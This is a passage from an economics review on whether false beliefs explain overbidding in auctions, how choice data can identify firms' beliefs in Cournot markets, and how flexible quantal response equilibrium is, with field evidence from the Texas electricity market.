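Only 13 of the 62 overbidders, or 21%, stopped overbidding in the way a correct belief would suggest, and 38 continued as before. Those who continued made few best replies to their own earlier bids: 23% in the first treatment, 15% in the second and 19% in the third. In the first treatment, they each gave up an average of $2.81 in expected profit, compared with typical earnings of about $18.50. Their median bids didn't fall between the two parts, and showing the earlier bids made no obvious difference.

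Part one of the third treatment provides another test, because its rules barred people from bidding less than their own number. Overbidding can be a best reply only if the rival might do that. Yet 60% of bids in part one were overbids, compared with 43% in the other two treatments, and the average overbid was almost the same size. People may have overbid more often only because they had fewer other ways to err, but theories based on false beliefs predict that they would overbid less often.

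Ivanov and colleagues conclude that their results cast serious doubt on these theories, at least for people new to the game, but they also describe some possible defences. People might use the same rule of thumb against any opponent, such as bidding the object's average value given their own number. They might fail to connect bids with numbers even when the bids are their own. Or they might understand how the opponent bids but forget what winning reveals. Cursed equilibrium could still predict bids reasonably well in each case, but the first and last defences give up the idea that people reason from a false belief about the opponent.

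### Is overbidding just a cheap mistake?

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, reply that Ivanov and colleagues misapplied the theories and that some of the results are compatible with models of false beliefs. They object that part two is a one-person decision problem, so level-k reasoning, which is about other players, makes no prediction there. They also question how Ivanov and colleagues classify bidders. With a broader definition of an overbidder, people clearly kept overbidding in part two for only 4 of the 11 numbers.

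Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) offer a different reply in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*. They observe that the equilibrium in this auction is unusually weak. If your rival bids exactly their own number, you can bid a million dollars without losing anything, because you pay only the rival's bid. Underbidding does cost you money, so even small errors tend to push bids upwards. Someone who bid correctly in part one and then faces their own correct bids in part two is in the same position, so their bids could even rise.

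Camerer and colleagues repeated the version that displays earlier bids with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology. They also reanalysed data from the 108 Ohio State participants in the two treatments without a minimum bid.

| | Ohio State | California Institute of Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Median bid, part one | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Median bid, part two | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Average bid, part one | 36,679 | 6.3 |
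| Highest bid, part one | 1,000,000 | 200 |

Neither group cut its bids when playing against itself, so the original result wasn't limited to one set of students. But the extreme bids were much rarer in the new experiment.

To see whether noise could explain the lack of change, Camerer and colleagues estimated how precisely each person responded to payoffs in part one. They used these estimates to predict bids in part two, assuming that people knew how the computer would bid. This noisy model predicted far better than a model in which people almost always best-reply for 36 of the 46 new participants. It also did better for 93 of the 108 Ohio State participants.

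Adding false beliefs to this account improves its fit only slightly. On a scale where random bidding scores 0 and a perfect description of the data scores 1, Camerer and colleagues' noisy model scores 0.54 on the new data with correct beliefs, 0.58 with cursed beliefs, and 0.59 with level-k beliefs. The estimated degree of cursedness, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0.2 in the new data and 0.5 in the Ohio State data. For 31 of the 46 new participants, none of the three models was clearly the best.

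This defense of false-belief models requires giving up exact best replies. Camerer and colleagues agree that every version with exact best replies fails badly. Their own account relies on large differences in precision between people. If everyone in the Ohio State data had to share the same precision, the best estimate would be completely random bidding. Nor can the account fully explain, by saying that mistakes cost little, why some people kept overbidding against their own earlier high bids, because the same bids now cost them money.

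### Knowing the opponent but missing the inference

*Decomposing the Winner's Curse* (2025), by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa, also had people bid against computers that copied each bidder's own past behaviour. (This is not the Nagel who helped develop level-k reasoning.) Cohen and Li read the results as evidence against taking cursed beliefs literally. Taken literally, a cursed bidder believes that a rival with a low number is as likely to bid high as one with a high number. It is hard to see how people could believe this about their own bids.

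Cohen and Li therefore prefer to describe cursedness as an error of inference. Their cursed bidder understands that rivals with higher numbers bid more, but doesn't use this when working out what the object is worth. They acknowledge that cursed rationalizability doesn't explain the mistakes people make when playing against their own past behaviour or in tasks with no opponent.

Such mistakes suggest that people have trouble with contingent reasoning, working out what would be true if some event occurred. Before knowing whether they will win, a bidder has to consider what winning would tell them. Someone can have an accurate belief about the opponent and still never consider this.

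The takeover game is a simple example of the problem. A buyer makes an offer for a company that is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer, but only the owner knows v. Suppose v is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. An offer of 60 succeeds only if v is 60 or less. The company is then worth, on average, 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is zero.

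In 2009, Charness and Levin replaced the owner with a card that the buyer turned over, so there was no opponent to hold beliefs about. People still offered too much. In a simpler version with only two possible values, presenting the problem as a choice between lotteries removed most of the overbidding. The lotteries spelled out what would happen after each offer, so people didn't have to work it out themselves.

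Ivanov and colleagues raise three concerns about this evidence. First, Charness and Levin didn't run the same game with a human seller, so they couldn't show whether the mistake was equally common there. Second, a takeover isn't an auction. Third, people may reason differently about a card than about another person. Ivanov and colleagues' experiment addresses the first two concerns directly and the third partly, since the computer copied a real person's bids.

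Misreading what acceptance reveals can make people offer too little as well as too much. In a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, buyers faced a computer whose strategy they knew. Cohen and Li calculate the best offers, along with the offers of a buyer who ignores the information in the seller's acceptance:

| Range of values to the seller | Best offer | Offer that ignores what acceptance reveals | Actual offers |
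|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | below 0.81 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | near 2.00 |

Random error could account for the low offers in the middle row, because an offer of 0.90 there earns only 0.005 less than the best offer, while an offer of 1.10 earns 0.10 less. But random error doesn't readily explain the high offers in the top row, where offering 0.50 too much lowers earnings by exactly as much as offering 0.50 too little. A desire to win would explain the top row but not the middle one. The failure to draw the right inference predicts the direction of the errors in both rows, although the errors were larger than it implies.

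Beliefs may still matter alongside this failure. In *The Winner's Curse*, Koch and Penczynski (2017) compare a simple common-value auction with a transformed version that doesn't require contingent reasoning, and they also help some participants form beliefs. Overbidding falls significantly in the transformed auction, and help with beliefs changes behaviour by a comparable amount in both games. Difficulty with contingent reasoning and difficulty forming beliefs have effects of similar size, and each makes the other worse. This conflicts with the strongest reading of Ivanov and colleagues' results, that beliefs play no part in overbidding.

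A Cournot firm that knows demand and its own costs doesn't need to make such an inference. Its beliefs about the rival could still be wrong in the ways that biased-belief equilibrium and level-k reasoning describe, and auction experiments can't rule that out.

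## What choices alone can reveal about beliefs

Suppose both firms in the running Cournot example produce 0.4, although the best reply to 0.4 is 0.3. The firms aren't playing the Nash equilibrium, but their quantities don't prove that they hold false beliefs about each other, because at least five explanations fit those quantities exactly.

| Explanation | What each firm does | Resulting condition |
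|---|---|---|
| Belief | thinks its rival produces 0.2 | q = (1 − 0.2)/2 |
| Estimation | thinks its output lowers the price half as much as it does | 1 − q − 0.4 = q/2 |
| Contract | pays its manager a bonus of 0.2 per unit, as if the unit cost were −0.2 | q = (1 + 0.2 − 0.4)/2 |
| Spite | subtracts half of its rival's profit from its own | q = (1 − 0.4/2)/2 |
| Reaction | expects its rival to cut output by half of any increase | 1 − q − 0.4 = q/2 |

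Every condition gives q = 0.4. Contracts and spite can explain this output without mistaken beliefs. Estimation and reaction share a condition because a rival that cut its output by half of any increase in the firm's output would cancel half of the firm's effect on the price. The contract's bonus of 0.2 per unit is also what both owners would choose if each maximized profit, because it changes a firm's output exactly as underestimating its rival's output by 0.2 does.

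### Telling the five apart

An experimenter could separate the explanations by fixing the rival's output and telling the firm the amount. The outputs below are calculated from the running example, not experimental results. The last column gives what the firm would say its rival produced in the original game.

| Explanation | Paid person fixed at 0.4 | Computer fixed at 0.4 | Computer fixed at 0.2 | Stated belief |
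|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.2 |
| Estimation | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.4 |
| Contract | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| Spite | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| Reaction | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

If the firm is told its rival's output and that output is fixed, it cuts back to 0.3, whether it had been producing more because of a false belief about the rival's output or because it expected the rival to react. A spiteful firm cuts back only when the rival is a computer that earns nothing. Changing the computer's output to 0.2 distinguishes a contract bonus, which adds 0.1 to the firm's best reply, from an estimation error, which raises it by a third. Asking the firm what it believes its rival will produce can then distinguish a false belief from an expected reaction.

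If choices vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.5 and 0.533 requires about 70 independent choices. Fixing the computer at zero would double the gap and reduce the number of choices needed to about 18.

It also matters when the firm's output is observed. A firm that has learned the wrong intercept from past prices, as in He and Libgober's model, first responds to a rival that produces 0.2 by producing 0.5, just like the firm with the bonus. It reaches 0.533 only after seeing the new prices and adjusting. More than one explanation can also apply to the same firm. A firm that expects its rival to produce 0.3 and pays a bonus of 0.1 also starts at 0.4, but would produce 0.35 against a rival fixed at 0.4.

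These tests would fail if the contract were more elaborate. *Naive analytics equilibrium* points out that owners could pay managers in a way that reproduces any estimation bias. In the Cournot example, a bonus of q²/4 instead of 0.2q leads the manager to produce exactly as much as a firm that estimates its effect on the price at half the true size, whatever the rival does. Only the contract and the firm's own estimates would then distinguish the two explanations. For competing goods sold at posted prices, the delegation theory predicts accurate estimates and pay that falls with sales, while naive analytics equilibrium (NAE) predicts biased estimates and pay based on profit.

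Choices that fit an estimation error don't establish NAE either. When both firms see only half of their own effect on the price, each earns 0.08, but either one would earn 0.083 if it saw only a third. Their biases therefore fail NAE's requirement that no other bias would earn a firm more.

### What a changing market reveals

Outside the laboratory, economists can't fix a rival's output at 0.2, so they have to rely on changes in demand and costs. Suppose demand grows, so that the price becomes 2 − q1 − q2. Estimation, spite and reaction all predict that each firm will produce 0.8, while a bonus of 0.2 per unit leads to 0.733. The belief explanation predicts 0.9 if each firm still expects its rival to produce 0.2, 0.8 if each sees half of its rival's output, and 0.733 if each underestimates it by 0.2. The first observation doesn't show which of these applies, because it reveals a belief at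 only one point, not how that belief changes.

Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, shows that this is a general problem. Economists have long used shifts in demand to measure how firms compete, a method Bresnahan proposed in 1982. They estimate a conjectural variation, which is how strongly a firm expects its rivals to react, and assume it stays the same when demand changes. But a firm that knows demand has risen should expect its rivals to respond, so its beliefs about what they will do need not stay the same. A shift in demand that identifies a fixed conjectural variation therefore can't separate beliefs from costs.

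If demand and a profit-maximising Cournot firm's unit cost c are known, an economist can use the firm's output q to calculate how much it believes its rival will produce, which is 1 − c − 2q. If the cost is unknown, the economist can recover only the sum of the belief and the cost. For example, two firms that each produce 0.3 could each have a cost of 0.1 and correctly believe that the other produces 0.3, or have a cost of 0.2 and mistakenly believe that the other produces 0.2.

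Aguirregabiria solves this by looking for something that changes a rival's costs but not the firm's own, such as the wage the rival pays. If the firm responds, it must have changed its belief about what the rival will do. Suppose the rival's wage rises and its output falls by 0.1. A Cournot firm that expects this fall raises its output by 0.05. If it raises output by only 0.02, it expected the rival to cut by 0.04.

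Quantity data reveal more about beliefs than price data. A Cournot firm's costs depend only on its own output, so knowing demand is enough to measure the change in its belief. A price-setting firm's sales, and therefore its costs, also depend on its rival's price. If those costs are unknown, the economist can identify only the ratio between two changes in belief, and needs data from three levels of the rival's cost to calculate it.

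These tests can miss some mistaken beliefs, which matters for biased-belief equilibrium (BBE). A firm that always underestimates its rival's output by 0.2 still predicts every change in that output correctly, so it passes a test based on changes. A firm that sees only half of its rival's output fails that test but passes one based on ratios, because halving every change doesn't alter their ratios. So a rejection is good evidence that beliefs are wrong, but a pass doesn't rule out the simplest kinds of wishful thinking.

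Biased beliefs are even harder to detect from choices without formulas for demand and cost. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, test for Nash play while assuming little more than that best replies all slope in a known direction. Their test therefore doesn't depend on guessing the shape of demand correctly. But a firm with a monotone biased belief also produces less, or at least no more, when its rival produces more. Its behaviour could be an accurate best reply in some other game of strategic substitutes, so a test that allows any such game can't distinguish biased beliefs from accurate ones.

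### Changing only the opponent's payoffs

Experimenters can create the variation that economists have to search for in markets, but they have usually relied on assumptions instead. Some assume that people value money in proportion to its amount and infer beliefs from choices, while others assume that beliefs are correct and infer how people value money. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, make neither assumption. They compare games in which one player's payoffs stay the same while the opponent's change. If the first player's choices change, that player's expectations about the opponent must have changed.

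Suppose the opponent plays left 20% of the time in one game, 50% in another and 80% in a third. For each game, let S be the expected payoff advantage that would explain how often the first player chooses a given action, allowing for random differences between people. With two actions, S is a linear function of the player's average belief. If beliefs are correct, they rise by equal steps from game to game, so S also changes by equal steps. If S instead changes by 1 and then by 3, beliefs are biased, whatever the player's attitude to money.

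Calculating S from choice frequencies requires knowing how those random differences are distributed. Aguirregabiria and Xie suggest learning this from a side payment, such as extra course credit, that a player gets for choosing one action, whatever the opponent does. The experimenter varies the payment at random and finds the amount at which half the players choose that action, which is the amount that exactly offsets S.

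The choices determine beliefs only up to two unknown constants, so this test also misses steady underestimation and proportional errors. To find the constants, the experimenter has to make a further assumption, such as that beliefs are correct in two of the games. When the player's own payoffs are symmetric, as in matching pennies, there is only one unknown constant. The test can then detect beliefs that are always 10 percentage points too high, but it still misses beliefs that stretch every probability away from 50% by the same proportion, which is roughly how player 2 erred in Friedman and Ward's experiment.

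Aguirregabiria and Xie reanalyse a matching pennies experiment by Goeree and Holt in which 25 students played the role whose payoffs never changed. They conclude that these players correctly predicted how their opponents would respond to different payoffs. But the test covered few players and can't detect proportional exaggeration, so it could have missed substantial errors in their predictions.

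In their second application, the data do reject the hypothesis that beliefs are correct. In a coordination game, where each player gains from cooperating only if enough others do, people expected too much cooperation when coordinating was difficult and too little when it was easy. The rejection holds when the alternative to cooperating pays relatively little. The estimated value of money also has an unusual shape, rising ever faster at low amounts and ever more slowly at high ones. An analyst who assumed a standard formula could have mistaken that curvature for a bias in beliefs.

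The published version, *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (2021), gives conditions for recovering each person's beliefs and value of money. *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* goes further by assuming no particular form for payoffs, private information or beliefs.

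### Noise that can fit anything

Random error can also explain choices without false beliefs. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), errors come from random shocks to players' payoffs. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if the analyst is free to choose the distribution of these shocks, QRE can fit any choice frequencies in any finite game, as long as every action has some chance of being played. Observing the same game thousands of times therefore doesn't help distinguish random error from false beliefs.

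The hawk–dove game shows how easily payoff shocks can produce the same choices as mistaken beliefs. In one BBE, overoptimistic players choose dove only a quarter of the time, although dove earns 0.625 and hawk 0.5. Players with correct beliefs would choose dove equally often if hawk's payoff received a shock of +0.25 three times out of four and −0.75 otherwise. These shocks average zero, but they make hawk's payoff higher than dove's exactly three times out of four. Requiring both actions to have the same distribution of shocks doesn't rule out this explanation, because the analyst can correlate the shocks so that hawk's is usually a little higher than dove's and occasionally much lower.

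Most applications use the logit formula, which does restrict behaviour, though how much depends on the game. In a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, logit QRE almost rules out one bad action but allows nearly any split between the other two, as long as the better one is at least as common. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating what a model could have produced before praising its fit.

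Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) wrote their reply, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, after seeing an earlier draft. They drop the shocks and restrict behaviour directly. Every action must have a positive probability of being played, and these probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action must become more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and actions with higher expected payoffs must be played more often than those with lower ones. The last requirement rules out hawk–dove players who choose dove a quarter of the time.

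It isn't harmless, though. Goeree and colleagues consider options worth 1, 2 and 3. The shocks to the first have a variance of 10, and the shocks to the others have a variance of only 0.01. People would then choose the option worth 1 far more often than the option worth 2. (Goeree and colleagues say people would choose the option worth 1 about half the time, but these variances imply about 26%.) They knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour. Wolff's game with the numbers 27, 30 and 33 now provides some, because people chose the most profitable number least often.

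A different restriction allows shocks but requires their distribution to stay the same across games. If all hawk–dove payoffs become ten times as large, the shocks that produced 25% dove now produce about 32% when both players behave alike, while the false belief that supported 25% still supports it. Rescaling payoffs can therefore separate the two explanations, provided the shocks don't grow with the payoffs. Haile and colleagues prove a general version for games that differ only in payoffs. If the analyst ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to the other, given how the opponents actually play, the frequency of the top action can't fall, nor can the combined frequency of the top two, the top three, and so on.

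### How much a theory allows and how well it predicts

If outcomes are spread evenly, a theory that permits a tenth of them will be right a tenth of the time by luck. Goeree and colleagues calculate the permitted share for a matching pennies game in which one player can win 9 instead of 1. Regular QRE permits 16.7% of all pairs of choice frequencies in this game. It permits only one pair when the payoffs are symmetric, and never more than 25% of pairs, however large the prize. Logit QRE with a separate error rate for each player permits the same pairs as regular QRE, so the logit formula adds no restriction here.

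We can do the same calculation for the running Cournot example, using all pairs of quantities between 0 and 1/2, the quantities that some belief could justify.

| What beliefs may be | Share of quantity pairs allowed |
|---|---|
| Correct (Nash equilibrium) | a single point |
| Biased but monotone, with no more profitable bias available (BBE) | 11% |
| The same, without monotonicity | 53% |
| Anything | 100% |

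Even with monotonicity, BBE's 11% target is easier to hit than the single point other theories predict, so BBE should get correspondingly less credit for hitting it.

In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues also predict a set of outcomes instead of a point. They aim to answer the objection that QRE needs an arbitrary formula and might not be falsifiable. Because the prediction is a set, the analyst can measure how flexible the theory is before collecting any data.

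Predicting behaviour in new games is a harder test than fitting behaviour in old ones, because a parameter estimated in one game can't be adjusted to fit the next. QRE has a mixed record on this test. Haile and colleagues note that most applications estimate a new error rate for each set of payoffs. In one study, a single distribution of errors explained behaviour across payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players name amounts and the lower amount sets the payment. But a study of auctions formally rejected a single distribution, and Camerer and colleagues found that a single distribution fitted poorly across their collection of games.

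Pooling different people can make a theory look worse than it is. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests the theory without assuming a formula for the errors. The test requires that, across a series of games, people's choices shift, on the whole, towards actions whose expected payoffs have risen. The pooled data from a set of matching pennies games fail the test, but more than half of the individual participants pass.

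*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion while also letting people differ in how they value money. It strongly rejects the logit formula, but can't reject quantal response for 70% of participants. Rejections become much more common under the assumptions that errors are logit, that people value money in proportion to its amount, and that everyone is identical. An economist who made those assumptions could mistake differences in tastes for false beliefs. The 30% who fail even the flexible test are better candidates for a theory of mistaken beliefs, though failing it doesn't show which mistake they made.

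### Beliefs of real firms

Aguirregabiria lists field studies that find biased or widely differing beliefs among firms. These studies cover American telephone companies and British electricity suppliers after deregulation, liquor shops in Washington State after a change in the law, and the early years of fast-food chains in Britain. Beliefs are more likely to be wrong in new or newly changed markets, and economists have looked for errors in those markets, so we can learn little from the list about how common such errors are in settled markets.

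The Texas electricity market offers unusually good evidence because economists have data on the firms' marginal costs. Each firm submits a schedule of how much power it will supply at each price, and economists can work out which schedule would have earned the most. In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008), large firms submitted schedules close to the most profitable ones. Several smaller firms submitted schedules that were much too steep, offering too little extra power as the price rose. Collusion, adjustment costs and transmission limits didn't account for the difference.

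*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) explains these bids with a cognitive hierarchy. The model fits the differences between firms well, including in data the economists hadn't used to estimate it. Larger firms and firms with more educated managers appear more sophisticated. Bidding errors raise the cost of producing electricity, so a merger that puts a small firm's plants under a better bidder could make the market more efficient.

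The size of the errors alone doesn't favour false beliefs over careless choices, since QRE also predicts larger mistakes where less money is at stake. Their consistent direction is harder to explain as noise. Small firms also moved closer to the benchmark over time, as we would expect if they were learning from costly mistakes. BBE and NAE explain errors that last because they are profitable, but nothing in these bids suggests that these errors were profitable.

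In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan study where retail chains open stores. They find significant evidence of biased beliefs. They also find that assuming correct beliefs makes competition between the chains look weaker than it is. The Cournot example shows how this can happen. When a rival raises its output by 0.1, a firm that sees only half of the rival's output cuts its own by 0.025 instead of 0.05. An economist who assumed the firm's beliefs were correct would conclude that the rival's output lowers the firm's price by half as much as it does.
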